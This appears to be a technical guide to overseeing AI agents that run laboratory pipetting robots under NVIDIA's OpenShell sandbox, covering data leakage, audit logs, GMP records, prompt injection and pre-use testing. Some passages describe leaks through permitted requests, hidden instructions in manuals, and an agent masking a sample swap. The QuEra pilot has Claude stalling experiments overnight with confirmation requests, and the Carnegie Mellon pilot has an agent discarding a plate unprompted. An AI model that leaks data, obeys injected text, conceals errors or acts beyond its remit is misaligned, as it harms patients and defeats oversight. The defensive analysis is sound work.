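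### How confidential data can still leave

NVIDIA presents network rules as the protection against an agent uploading files to unauthorized destinations. The rules offer much less protection when the destination is authorized, because they check a request's destination and type but usually not whether its text contains a patient's diagnosis.

To get useful answers from an outside AI model, the agent has to send it information. The agent could disclose a patient's record, even accidentally, in a request that follows every rule.

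An agent with read-only access to a website can still leak information, because the web addresses it requests can contain data. For example, an agent looking up a DNA standard could include a patient's name in the search terms, and the supplier's server would probably record it. Allowing only exact paths and limiting search terms reduces this risk.

Some destinations also serve many customers. One sample policy in NVIDIA's reference gives full access to the general address of Google's cloud storage. If a laboratory copied that rule, the agent could upload results to another customer's storage area, if that customer accepted uploads from strangers. The laboratory should limit the rule to the path of its own storage area.

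A system inside the laboratory can also send data outside it. For example, if the agent puts a patient's name in the title of a pipetting run and the instrument computer sends its run records to a cloud analytics service, the name leaves the laboratory even though the agent contacted only the robot.

OpenShell can filter the content of requests before it adds credentials. Its built-in filter recognises only one common format for access keys, and NVIDIA does not guarantee that it will catch every one. A laboratory can connect its own filter, for example to block anything that looks like a patient number. Such a filter would catch many accidental disclosures, but it would miss numbers that an agent spells out in words or encodes.

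Keeping the confidential data out of the sandbox is much more reliable. The DNA job needs concentrations and volumes, and the agent can identify each sample by its well. A separate system can keep the list that matches wells to patients and add the names to the results after the agent has finished.

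## Reading the audit log and keeping laboratory records

OpenShell's audit log is a text file with one event per line. The lines below are invented but follow the format in NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*. They cover part of the DNA job, including the agent's attempt to correct the concentration of well C4 in the sample database.

```
2026-12-04T19:02:11.204Z OCSF NET:OPEN [INFO] ALLOWED /usr/local/bin/fetch-plate(212) -> samples.lab.example:443 [policy:sample_database engine:opa]
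2026-12-04T19:02:11.291Z OCSF HTTP:GET [INFO] ALLOWED GET https://samples.lab.example/plates/P0412/concentrations [policy:sample_database engine:opa]
2026-12-04T19:03:40.518Z OCSF HTTP:PATCH [MED] DENIED PATCH https://samples.lab.example/plates/P0412/wells/C4 [policy:sample_database engine:opa] [reason:l7 deny]
2026-12-04T19:05:27.090Z OCSF NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/curl(240) -> supplier.example:443 [policy:- engine:opa] [reason:no matching policy]
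2026-12-04T19:41:02.733Z OCSF HTTP:POST [INFO] ALLOWED POST https://fluent1.lab.example/mcp [policy:fluent engine:opa]
```

Each line starts with the time. "OCSF" stands for the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a standard format for security records, and is followed by the type of event, its severity and OpenShell's decision. The line then shows the program and destination for a connection, or the method and address for a web request. The brackets at the end contain the rule that applied and, for a refusal, the reason. "No matching policy" means that no rule allows the connection, while "l7 deny" means that a rule about individual requests blocked the request.

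In this example, the agent read the concentrations, failed to change one, and failed to open a supplier's website with the download program curl. At 19:41 it sent a request to the Fluent's MCP server. The log line for that request matters most to the laboratory, but simulating a plan and starting the robot could produce identical lines, because MCP calls normally go to the same address with the same method. NVIDIA's examples do not include an MCP call, so a laboratory should call each tool once and check whether its version of OpenShell records the tool's name. If it doesn't, the MCP server needs its own log.

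The audit log's severity levels reflect security and don't account for the value of the samples. An allowed request gets the lowest level, "INFO", even if it starts the wrong plan on the last of a biopsy sample.

The wording of the reasons varies too. In NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*, a connection that no rule allows has the reason "transparent_tcp_policy_denied" instead of "no matching policy". A script that finds refusals should therefore search for "DENIED" and "BLOCKED" rather than a particular reason.

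### Requests that the log can miss

Tecan says that OpenShell records every access request, and NVIDIA's promotional pages make similar promises, such as "No connection bypasses logging." But *Accessing Logs*, part of NVIDIA's technical documentation, warns that neither the log files nor the copy in the gateway guarantees a complete history. If events arrive faster than OpenShell can write them, it drops some instead of holding up the agent's traffic. That is reasonable for most software, and a single agent with one robot is unlikely to produce that many events. However, a laboratory that has to account for every change might prefer the agent to stop until logging works again.

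Laboratories are more likely to lose the log because of where OpenShell stores it. The gateway holds the log in memory, keeps only the latest 2,000 lines for each sandbox, and loses them when it restarts or somebody deletes the sandbox. An agent that makes six requests a minute, each logged in two lines, would reach that limit in less than three hours. The supervisor also writes a log file each day but keeps only the latest three, and under Docker these files disappear when the supervisor's container stops. A laboratory that replaces the sandbox for each study therefore loses the old log unless it has saved a copy elsewhere.

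The simplest solution is to have OpenShell send each event to a separate log server as it happens. This is off by default. An administrator can turn it on in the gateway's configuration file:

```toml
[openshell.gateway.otlp]
endpoint = "https://logs.lab.example:4317"

[openshell.gateway.otlp.ocsf]
enabled = true
```

The server then receives the full record of each event, including a unique event number and usually the name of the sandbox. The agent does not get the server's password and so cannot use it to alter the log. Delivery can still fail, and NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* calls the collection of these records "best-effort".

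The log also doesn't list the files that the agent opens. When a sandbox starts, OpenShell records how many file rules it applied and which folders it had to skip, but it puts these entries in a different log from the network events. NVIDIA has a promotional page about which sandbox logs every file access and network call. NVIDIA says there that OpenShell logs the network calls and that Landlock "provides a boundary for all file access", but this doesn't mean that file access is recorded. If the agent plans the DNA job from last month's concentrations, and the old file is in a folder it may read, the log will not show the mistake.

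### Access requests and the agent's decisions

Tecan also writes of "making every agent decision auditable". NVIDIA's similar promise of a "full audit trail of every allow and deny decision" refers to decisions by OpenShell, such as whether the agent may contact the sample database. If the agent decides to take 12.5 µL from well C4, that volume does not appear in OpenShell's log.

Tecan may record the agent's decisions elsewhere in its software. Tecan's sentence also describes work that the two companies "continue to advance", so it could describe a goal rather than a finished feature. A laboratory should ask Tecan to show the complete record of one run and try to use it to answer the questions in this table.

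| Question | Answer in OpenShell's records? | Other record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent contact the sample database? | Yes, with the time and program | None |
| Did it try to reach a forbidden website? | Yes | None |
| Who changed the network rules during the run? | Yes, if users log in individually | The rules before and after |
| What concentration did the agent use for C4? | No | The plan and the agent's messages |
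| Why did it choose 12.5 µL? | No | The plan and the agent's messages |
| Did the robot transfer 12.5 µL? | No | The instrument's run file and a measurement |
| Whose sample was in C4? | No | Sample tracking |
| Who approved the plan? | No | A signed approval |

### The records to keep for each run

The laboratory should save the exact plan that somebody approved, along with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone can check that the robot received the same version. It should also save the agent's messages, including the request, the data the agent received, and the inputs it gave to each tool.

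Some agent programs produce traces, which are running records of their calls to the model and to tools. OpenShell can help collect the messages by forwarding these traces to a server, labeled with the sandbox's number. This feature is also off by default, and it works only if the agent produces traces in a common format called OpenTelemetry. OpenSearch, a project whose software stores such traces, lists the model's input and output messages as optional fields, so a valid trace can omit the text that would explain the 12.5 µL.

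Traces are weaker evidence than OpenShell's log because they come from the agent, and a faulty agent can leave things out. The two are most useful together. OpenShell assigns a number to each web request it inspects and returns that number to the agent's program, which can include it in the trace. If a request appears in OpenShell's log but not in the trace, someone should find out why. The messages in a trace may contain confidential data, so the laboratory should protect them as carefully as the results.

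The record also needs the exact version of the model, the agent's standing instructions, and the versions of the agent program and OpenShell. A name such as "GPT-6.2" or "Claude" is not enough, because a provider may offer several versions under similar names.

OpenShell numbers each revision of the network rules and can retrieve old revisions, but these omit the rules it adds with a credential. Because operators can change the rules during a run, the laboratory should save the output of `openshell policy get <name> --full` at the start of the run and after every change.

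The laboratory's instrument records need to include FluentControl's run file, the versions of the method and liquid classes, any errors, and the response to each error. Barcode scans should connect each position on the deck to a particular tube or plate. The laboratory should also keep the measurements made after the run, because the run file can report the wrong volumes.

### One run number and one clock

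These records come from at least four systems, and matching them by hand would take hours. The laboratory should give each run a number and include it in every record. In OpenShell, the laboratory can create one sandbox per run and put the number in its name, for example `run-0412-03`, so that the full event records include it automatically. The MCP server can reject any plan without a run number and pass the number to FluentControl as a variable. The approval and the measurement file should also include it.

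The clocks also have to agree. OpenShell's log uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while the Windows computer next to the robot probably shows local time, which in Switzerland is one hour ahead in winter and two in summer. A wrong clock causes more trouble. If somebody approves a plan at 19:40, the robot starts at 19:41 and its computer is three minutes slow, the run file will show a start at 19:38, two minutes before the approval. An inspector could reasonably conclude that the agent had started without permission. All the computers should set their clocks from the same time server, and the run record should note any difference found at the start.

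### Rules for regulated laboratories

A research laboratory can mostly choose which of these records to keep. Laboratories that make or test medicines often cannot.

In the United States, the main rule on electronic records is Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) gives the text in force in August 2026. Part 11 covers electronic records that other FDA regulations require, except certain food records, and electronic records that companies submit to the agency under US drug and public health law. A drug maker's test results for each batch therefore fall under Part 11, but records from early drug discovery and basic university research usually do not, because no FDA rule requires them.

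Part 11 requires companies to validate their systems, limit access to authorised people, and keep an audit trail, which is a secure, time-stamped record of people's actions in creating, changing or deleting electronic records. A change must not hide the earlier information, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the electronic record.

OpenShell's audit log does not meet this requirement by itself. If a policy lets the agent edit the sample database and the agent changes the concentration for well C4 from 40 to 4 ng/µL, OpenShell records that the agent sent a request to change the well, but not the old or new concentration. The database has to preserve the old value and record who changed it. OpenShell also stores its log only temporarily, for far less time than the years a company may have to keep its records.

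According to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA announced in 2003 that it would not, for the time being, enforce Part 11's own provisions on validation, audit trails, and the retention and copying of records. The other rules that require these records still apply, and regulators have since paid more attention to whether data are complete and accurate. A company would be unwise to treat the 2003 policy as permission to do without an audit trail.

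Annex 11 of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computer systems at companies that make medicines and their active substances, including in the laboratories that test them. The current version, from 2011, asks companies to consider, based on risk, automatically recording changes and deletions that matter for GMP. It says they should also document the reason for each one. OpenShell gives a reason when it refuses a request, but it doesn't give the agent's reason for making a change. IntuitionLabs (2026) notes that the legal obligations come from EU legislation, and the guide explains how to meet them.

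The EU is revising Annex 11 and has proposed a new Annex 22 on AI. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the revised Annex 11 would strengthen requirements for audit trails, electronic signatures and supplier oversight. A drug maker using agentic control would then have more reason to ask Tecan how it checks new versions of OpenShell.

The draft Annex 22 would have a bigger effect on Tecan's system. It says companies should not use large language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under that wording, a drug maker could not let a language-model agent plan the test that decides whether it can sell a batch. For less critical work, a qualified person would be responsible for checking that the model's output is suitable, and the company should keep records of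 those checks.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why checking one output at a time may not be enough. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, had a client that used AI to judge how serious manufacturing problems were. The quality team approved each judgement because each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results, they found that the tool had never rated any problem at one site as high risk, though some should have been. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", but the other site did packaging. A laboratory that checks an agent's plans one at a time could miss a similar pattern, so it should keep records in a form it can compare across hundreds of runs.

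The exclusion of language models may not stay in the final text. In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reported from an industry conference that the draft attracted about 1,300 comments and that many stakeholders asked for risk-based rules instead of a ban. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* says that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing its position and arranged a workshop on possible safeguards for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

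On 4 November, Annex 22 was still a draft. The EMA aimed to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026, but Scilife, which sells quality-management software, notes that this is not the date the rules would take effect. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until a revised one replaces it. According to Paris, the drafting group had about 2,900 comments on that revision to consider. A drug maker planning an installation now cannot count on being allowed to use an agent for critical work.

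Tecan promotes uses that include drug discovery and making treatments for individual patients. Most drug discovery falls outside both sets of rules, so it is the easier place to start, while making a treatment for an individual patient can fall under them. A hospital laboratory that only tests patients' samples usually must follow different rules, and should ask its accrediting body what records it expects.

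### Who signs for the agent's work

Part 11 requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Only one individual may use each electronic signature, and the company must verify that individual's identity. These rules are written for human signers, so an agent cannot sign.

OpenShell makes it easy to break this rule by accident. If an administrator stores a scientist's login as a credential, the agent could approve its own plan in the scientist's name without ever seeing the password. Logins that people use for signing should never be stored in OpenShell.

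Authorship is less clear when an agent calculates 96 volumes and a scientist approves them. An agent can choose what to do, whereas a laboratory balance only reports a weight, and nobody calls it the author of its records. The most honest solution is to name the agent as the source of the plan, with its account and versions, and have the scientist sign for approval. If the scientist signs as the author, the record implies that they worked out volumes they may only have reviewed.

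A closed loop may run without a person approving each plan. Instead, a person can sign the limits and the stopping rule, and the record of each run can refer to that signed document. Part 11 dates from 1997 and the current Annex 11 from 2011, long before laboratories used such agents, so a regulated laboratory should discuss this arrangement with its quality department before relying on it.

### The "black box" problem

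People call an AI model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it produces those outputs. Wehrenberg proposes keeping managers involved and tracking every AI action. Tracking is useful, but a record of actions doesn't explain the model's reasoning. For example, OpenShell's log would look the same whether the agent calculated 12.5 µL correctly or copied it from the neighbouring well.

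The agent's messages reveal more, but they are not a reliable explanation either, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

Reviewers can check much laboratory work without knowing what happened inside the model. For example, a reviewer can divide 500 ng by 40 ng/µL to confirm a volume of 12.5 µL. This requires the correct inputs and a formula, both of which the laboratory can keep.

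The problem is harder when there is no formula, such as when the agent discards a surprising measurement as an error. It may have found a real fault or removed a result that did not fit its hypothesis, and it could write a convincing explanation either way. The laboratory can avoid relying on that explanation by setting a rule before the run, such as repeating any measurement whose two readings differ by more than 20 per cent. Ordinary code can then apply the rule, and a reviewer can check every case.

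## Errors and misuse that access rules do not stop

OpenShell controls whether an agent may send a command to an instrument, but does not check whether the command is correct. Suppose well C4 on a plate of DNA samples is at 40 ng/µL and its neighbour C5 at 400 ng/µL. To dilute C4 to 10 ng/µL, the robot should take 12.5 µL from it and add 37.5 µL of diluent. If the plan takes the 12.5 µL from C5 instead, the diluted sample will be at 100 ng/µL, ten times the target. The policy lets the agent read the concentrations, submit the plan and start it after approval, so OpenShell forwards every request and logs each one as allowed.

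### Mistakes that look like normal work

A volume limit would not stop the C5 mistake, because 12.5 µL is an ordinary amount and the total still fits in the well. A simulation would not stop it either, because the arm can reach both C4 and C5. Measuring DNA concentration in the finished plate would reveal the mistake, but only because the two samples started at different concentrations. If C5 had also been at 40 ng/µL, the concentration in the finished well would be 10 ng/µL even though the well contained the wrong person's DNA.

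With patients' samples, the swap is much worse than the wrong concentration, and an agent could hide it by correcting the concentration. If the agent measures 100 ng/µL and dilutes the well tenfold, the well will be at the expected 10 ng/µL but still contain the wrong person's DNA.

A short program can catch both problems before the robot moves. It would read the concentrations from the sample database, multiply each one by the planned volume, and reject any well that does not come to 500 ng unless the scientist has accepted it as an exception. It would also reject any transfer that changes a sample's position, because in this job every sample should keep its position on the new plate. The program must not take the concentrations from the agent's plan, or it will only confirm that the agent multiplied correctly.

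An agent can also make mistakes because it doesn't understand what is happening in the liquid. In one pilot of Anthropic's hardware specification, the drug company Genentech had Claude find the best pipetting speeds for water and a protein solution. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the pilots by the technology firm noze, Claude recovered from failed tip pickups by itself. But when bubbles caused an error, it retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Staff had to explain that bubbles were the cause and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed that advice for the rest of the run.

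Each of those retries was a legitimate command. A limit of, say, two retries per well would have stopped them without anyone having to anticipate bubbles.

### Physical hazards and safe stops

Some permitted commands can hurt people. Many DNA extraction kits contain guanidine salts, which give off toxic gas on contact with bleach, and laboratories routinely use bleach to decontaminate waste. An agent could mistakenly add a bleach rinse to an extraction protocol. Each volume would be within its limit, and the instrument software would record only that two liquids were going into the same trough. Ordinary code would catch the error if it checked the plan against a list of reagents that must never share a container, as would a technician who read the plan and knew what the kit contained.

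An interlock protects against a different kind of danger. If somebody opens the guard door while the arm is moving, a switch stops the arm. The switch should work even if the agent, the instrument software and the network have all failed, so none of them should be able to override it. But the switch only detects whether the door is open, so it would not stop the bleach from being added.

There is little reason to put AI into the interlock itself, because a plain door switch is cheaper and much easier to test. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers safety functions that rely on AI, and The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* notes that machinery safety functions will soon need assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body.

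Stopping immediately is not always safest. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for robots that lose their authorisation. A liquid handler needs them when OpenShell terminates the agent or an operator withdraws its access during a run. The arm should stop at once if a person's hand is under it, but if only the agent's database token has expired, the robot could finish the current column, switch off the heater and leave the plate on a cooled position. The laboratory should decide which events trigger which kind of stop, and it should not rely on the agent to carry out an orderly stop, because the agent may no longer be running.

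### Instructions hidden in documents and data

A laboratory agent reads text that its user did not write, such as supplier manuals, sample names, database comments and error messages from instruments. Prompt injection occurs when the agent mistakes some of this text for an instruction and follows it. Language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of input and do not always distinguish between them.

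An agent can mistake text it reads for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this, but it can also happen by accident. For example, a kit manual might say to discard the remaining sample after a certain step, which makes sense for the kit's own procedure. An agent that consulted the manual only to check a volume could add the discard step to a plan for irreplaceable samples.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Duke University in which an agent writes the control code for trapped-ion experiments. The researchers assume that the agent is not malicious but may issue unsafe commands because it reasons badly or reads hostile text, for example in experiment logs or error messages, so their protections do not depend on its cooperation. The same assumption is right for an agent that controls a pipetting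 robot.

OpenShell is more useful against hidden instructions than against ordinary mistakes. If hidden instructions lead the agent to send results to an unknown server, OpenShell blocks the connection and logs the attempt. But they could also lead the agent to change a volume or leave out a control, using only the tools it is allowed to use. This would look like any other run in the log, so the laboratory would have to rely on the same checks that catch ordinary mistakes.

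The laboratory can also reduce the amount of free text that reaches the agent. In the DNA job, the sample database can return only well positions and numbers, which leaves no room for written instructions. For documents, one agent without instrument access can read the manuals and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as volume and temperature. A person or a program checks the form, and a second agent, which never reads the manuals, prepares the run. This is less convenient, because the second agent cannot look up an unfamiliar error message. Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents is also worthwhile, but not something to rely on.

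### Tests of models on laboratory safety

If agents could reliably recognise hazards, many of these protections would matter less. Researchers have tested whether they can, mostly using models that are now out of date.

In *LabSafety Bench*, an early test, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust models too much. The test combines multiple-choice questions with descriptions of laboratory situations in which the model must identify the hazards itself. No model scored above 70 per cent on identifying hazards, while the best did clearly better on the multiple-choice questions. Identifying hazards is closer to what a laboratory needs, because researchers there have no list of possible answers to choose from. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

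In March 2026, Sun, Chi and colleagues published *LABSHIELD*, a more realistic test. They built 164 tasks from scenes recorded at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink by a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. Each task has one of four danger levels. From the lowest level to the highest, the robot may go ahead, should check its work, should stop and alert a person, or must refuse. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions, then list the hazards in a scene, explain the danger and write a plan.

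GPT-5.2 had the best overall safety score in the main comparison, 53.7 out of 100, while people with training in the field scored 87.3. This does not mean that GPT-5.2 was unsafe about half the time, because the score averages ten different measures. Some of the separate results are easier to interpret:

| Result | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 76.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |
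| Share of the annotators' hazards found | 70.4% | 67.5% | 84.8% |
| Share of named hazards on the annotators' list | 41.8% | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| Danger underestimated, two highest levels | 32.9% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

The false alarms in the third row are mostly a nuisance, and some may be real hazards that the annotators left out. The last row is more serious because GPT-5.2 rated the danger too low in about a third of the tasks where it should have stopped or refused.

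The models' multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to their other results. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered 73.2 per cent of those questions correctly, but their safety scores were 41.7 and 51.2. The models also tended to overlook transparent glassware. When Sun and colleagues removed the safety rules from the prompts, safety performance fell substantially. Adding the laboratory's own rules to the agent's instructions is therefore an easy improvement, although it does not enforce them.

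Current leading models came out after this test and would probably do better, but it is hard to guess by how much. A liquid handler is also an easier case than a robot at a sink, because most objects on its deck have fixed positions and known contents.

Models may be worse at detecting a hazard from several moderately high sensor readings than from one very high reading. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models were nearly perfect when one reading exceeded its limit, which a simple alarm can also detect. None gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high but below their limits. A laboratory that knows which combinations are dangerous, such as solvent vapour and a hot surface, should write a fixed rule for them instead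 of relying on the agent.

### Requests for dangerous work

A user may also deliberately ask for something harmful. OpenShell's rules apply to the agent's programs and destinations, which can be the same for a vaccine project and an attempt to make a dangerous pathogen. Protection against this has to come from the AI model, the companies that supply biological materials, and the laboratory.

Developers train many models to refuse such requests. Anthropic focuses its misuse safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 it activated a stricter level of protection that also guards against theft of the model. Refusals are useful, but a model that receives only a list of wells and volumes may be unable to tell what is in the tubes. Refusals can also hinder legitimate work, because a hospital laboratory has good reasons to handle dangerous microbes.

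A laboratory that runs an open model on its own computers keeps its data on site, but it loses any monitoring by the model's provider, and somebody could retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. Such a laboratory should add its own checks on who uses the agent and for what.

Some newer tests measure how models respond to misuse. *SOSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers six scientific fields, because many older tests used requests that took little scientific knowledge to understand. *SafeSci*, with 250,000 test items, distinguishes safety knowledge from risk. This matters because a model can identify something as dangerous and still help with it. Tecan has not named the model behind its agents, so a buyer cannot look up its results on either test.

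Many companies that make DNA to order also verify that the customer exists and has a legitimate use for the DNA, and they compare the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. A specialist reviews any worrying match. These checks work the same way whether a person or an AI agent designed the sequence. Their strictness varies by company and country, and they do not cover material that a laboratory already has.

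An agent therefore shouldn't be able to order DNA by itself. Its requests should go through the laboratory's normal purchasing process, with a named person responsible for each order. On the robot, the laboratory can restrict the agent to approved methods and registered materials, and have its biosafety officer review anything new. Companies that run experiments for outside customers also need to check those customers, because they may never meet the person who wrote the request.

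### Comparing the protections

The Duke system, for example, uses fixed limits. A command from the agent can reach the equipment only with an authorisation token for that exact command. Before authorising a script, a filter runs it in a simulation and compares every operation with the limits for each device, such as a maximum output voltage. The filter blocks anything outside the limits. If a device has no limits set, the filter refers commands for it to a person.

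Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out of the filter any check on whether an experiment makes sense, which keeps its task small enough to verify. But the simulated light detector always returns a count of zero, so the filter checks only one branch of a script that reacts to measurements, much as FluentControl's context check does. Also, if an operator tightens a limit, a script that passed under the old one can still run until the operator cancels its approval. A laboratory should therefore clear all stored approvals whenever it changes a limit.

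Two hazardous devices are also off limits to the agent. The filter rejects any script that operates the oxygen supply, and the oven that provides the atoms is not connected to the agent. Leaving a device disconnected is better where possible, because it does not rely on anyone writing a rule correctly.

For a liquid handler, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Protection | Catches | Misses |
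|---|---|---|
| Fixed volume and speed limits | 125 µL instead of 12.5 µL | 12.5 µL from the wrong well |
| Interlocks | An open guard door | A wrong but mechanically safe transfer |
| Barcode checks | The wrong plate on the deck | The wrong well on the right plate |
| Recalculation from the database | A wrong volume or source well | A wrong number in the database |
| Control samples | A degraded reagent, contamination | A mistake in one ordinary well |
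| Measurement after the run | A wrong concentration | Swapped samples at equal concentrations |
| Human approval | A plan that does not suit its purpose | One bad row out of 96 |

Another drawback of control samples and final measurements is that they come after the robot has used the sample, which may be too late for a biopsy. Recalculation takes very little computation and can be done beforehand, so it should be the first check for jobs that have a formula.

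Human approval is the most flexible protection, but also the easiest to waste on checks that code could do. A person who has to check 96 multiplications will soon stop checking them properly. It is better to leave those to code and ask the person whether the samples are replaceable, whether the controls are adequate, and why the experiment is needed. Too many questions from the agent can also delay work. In a pilot at the quantum computer maker QuEra, Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before slightly risky actions, and some experiments waited all night. QuEra's team still preferred this to an agent that was not careful enough, and most laboratories would agree when samples are irreplaceable.

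### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's hardware specification, the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), puts some of these limits in the software closest to the device. Each device gets a driver with simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. The driver also lets agents find the device on a network through a standard format.

Besides commands, the driver can contain users' descriptions of the device in ordinary language, including facts usually recorded in a paper manual or remembered by a technician, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users can write these descriptions themselves or have an agent interview them. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles. An agent can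 operate the device through MCP, typed commands or code files, and Anthropic says any AI model can use the standard.

This is a sensible place for limits because the agent can read them before it plans, and the driver can still refuse if the agent ignores them. But the limits depend on what technicians describe. If a technician forgets to mention that a reagent must stay below 40 °C, the reference file may omit that limit. Somebody who knows the machine should check every number in the file and try to exceed each one in a safe test.

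The most relevant evidence comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras. They created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, especially for the rotated plate, because that fault could ruin every sample on the plate. But six is a small number, and all six faults concern the state of the equipment rather than an action such as taking 12.5 µL from C5.

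The same agent later discarded a plate on its own because the measurements fitted the expected curve poorly, then repeated the experiment at lower concentrations. That appears to have been the right decision, but with scarce samples, a person should have made it.

QuEra's pilot suggests another way to use an agent safely. Claude spent a night improving a script that restores a laser's frequency. The finished script, running without the agent, worked in 695 of 700 trials, compared with 58 per cent for the earlier, hand-built version. A laboratory could do the same with a common pipetting job by having the agent write the method, testing it thoroughly, and then running it without the agent. This does not suit experiments that change every day, but it prevents the agent from making new mistakes during routine runs.

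Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. When noze checked on 29 August, the text of the specification was not public and there was no written security model, so outsiders could not tell how strictly a driver must enforce its limits.

### Combining the standard with OpenShell

OpenShell and the driver could work well together because they check different things. OpenShell can restrict which programs reach the driver and supply the credential, while the driver can reject an excessive volume or speed. If the agent requested 125 µL from a sample with a limit of 50 µL, OpenShell would forward the request and the driver would refuse it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* raises the issues of permissions and monitoring, which OpenShell is meant to address. Neither OpenShell nor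 the driver would catch the C5 mistake, so the laboratory would still need its own recalculation.

If a driver had a single "write" tool for every setting, the laboratory would have to allow all changes or none, because OpenShell cannot check a tool's inputs. For example, the laboratory could not let the agent set a shaking speed without also letting it start a run. Separate tools for separate actions would solve this.

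Code files are another potential gap. If the agent's code runs inside the sandbox, each command to the driver goes through OpenShell. But if the agent sends the file to the instrument's computer to run there, OpenShell handles only the transfer, and everything afterwards depends on the driver. Automatic device discovery also fits poorly with OpenShell's list of approved destinations, so an operator would probably have to enter each device by hand, which is a reasonable precaution for a robot that can destroy samples.

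Tecan is involved in both projects. Anthropic lists it among the companies adding support for the standard, which Tecan is doing so that agents can "discover and operate" Fluent liquid handlers directly. But Tecan does not mention the standard in its December release, and Anthropic does not mention OpenShell in its announcement, so neither is evidence that anyone has used the two together. A buyer should ask Tecan whether its agentic control uses such a driver, who sets the driver's limits, and whether an agent that operates a Fluent "directly" still goes through FluentControl's own checks.

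## Testing an installation before use

No widely accepted test exists yet for an AI agent that controls laboratory robots. Anthropic was still developing safety evaluations with partner laboratories when it previewed its hardware standard in August. A laboratory therefore has to build its own tests from methods that already work for network security, pipetting and software.

It makes sense to start with tests that cannot harm anything and to put valuable samples on the deck last. The table gives one possible order of tests for diluting 96 DNA samples to 10 ng/µL. Its limits are suggestions, and a laboratory with scarce samples should tighten them.

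| Stage | What counts as a pass | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Access tests | OpenShell blocks every forbidden request and forwards every permitted one | IT security lead |
| Simulation only | 300 varied jobs, with no wrong volume or well that the automatic checks miss | Automation specialist |
| Water or dye runs | Every channel within its volume limits, every well as planned, safe behaviour in deliberate failures | Automation specialist |
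| Control samples | 9 to 11 ng/µL in every well, clean blanks, no swapped samples | Scientist responsible for the assay |
| Supervised real runs | 60 clean runs before staff stop watching the robot, 300 before they stop approving each plan | Scientist and laboratory manager |
| Less supervision | Regular spot checks stay within the same limits | Laboratory manager |

Someone other than the person who set up the system should sign. A regulated laboratory also needs its quality department to approve the test plan in advance.

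### Requests that OpenShell must block

The tester should send forbidden requests from an ordinary script inside the sandbox. If the tester asks the agent to read patients' records instead, the model may refuse, and the test will show nothing about OpenShell. For the DNA job, the script should try to:

- read the patients' names for the plate
- change the concentration of well C4
- call a tool that deletes a pipetting method
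- start a plan that nobody has approved
- write to the folder of approved methods
- contact a supplier's website.

The MCP server, not OpenShell, must reject the unapproved plan. The tests should use a copy of the database and a robot with an empty deck, since a request that should fail might succeed.

A request can also fail for reasons unrelated to the rule being tested. If the tester uses the download program curl to read the patients' names, OpenShell blocks curl, and the rule about which records the agent may read remains untested. The tester has to use a program that the policy allows. The request also fails if the server is switched off. The test passes only if the log shows that the policy blocked the request. In the log examples in NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, a blocked request appears as "DENIED", while a server that did not respond appears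 as "NET:FAIL".

Testing permitted requests matters for a similar reason. If OpenShell loads an invalid policy file from disk, it falls back to a restrictive default, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema*. Every forbidden request would then fail, but the agent's real work might fail too.

NVIDIA says the agent's program receives a "403 Forbidden" reply when it makes a request that breaks a rule about individual requests and the rule is in "enforce" mode. If the log shows a violation but the request succeeds, the rule is still in "audit" mode and the test has failed.

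### Hundreds of jobs in simulation

Simulation is inexpensive, so difficult requests should be tried there. The test set should include samples that are too dilute, samples with too little liquid left, a missing concentration, a file that lists the wells in a different order, and a file that lists concentrations in nanograms per millilitre instead of per microlitre. Several people should write the requests, because small changes in wording can affect what an agent does.

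An agent may handle a request correctly four times and get it wrong the fifth, so the tester should repeat each request. Ordinary code can compare the agent's plans with the right answers. The laboratory should count both the agent's total errors and the errors that get past the checks. If the agent makes 30 errors in 300 jobs and the checks catch all 30, the system passes, but it depends heavily on those checks.

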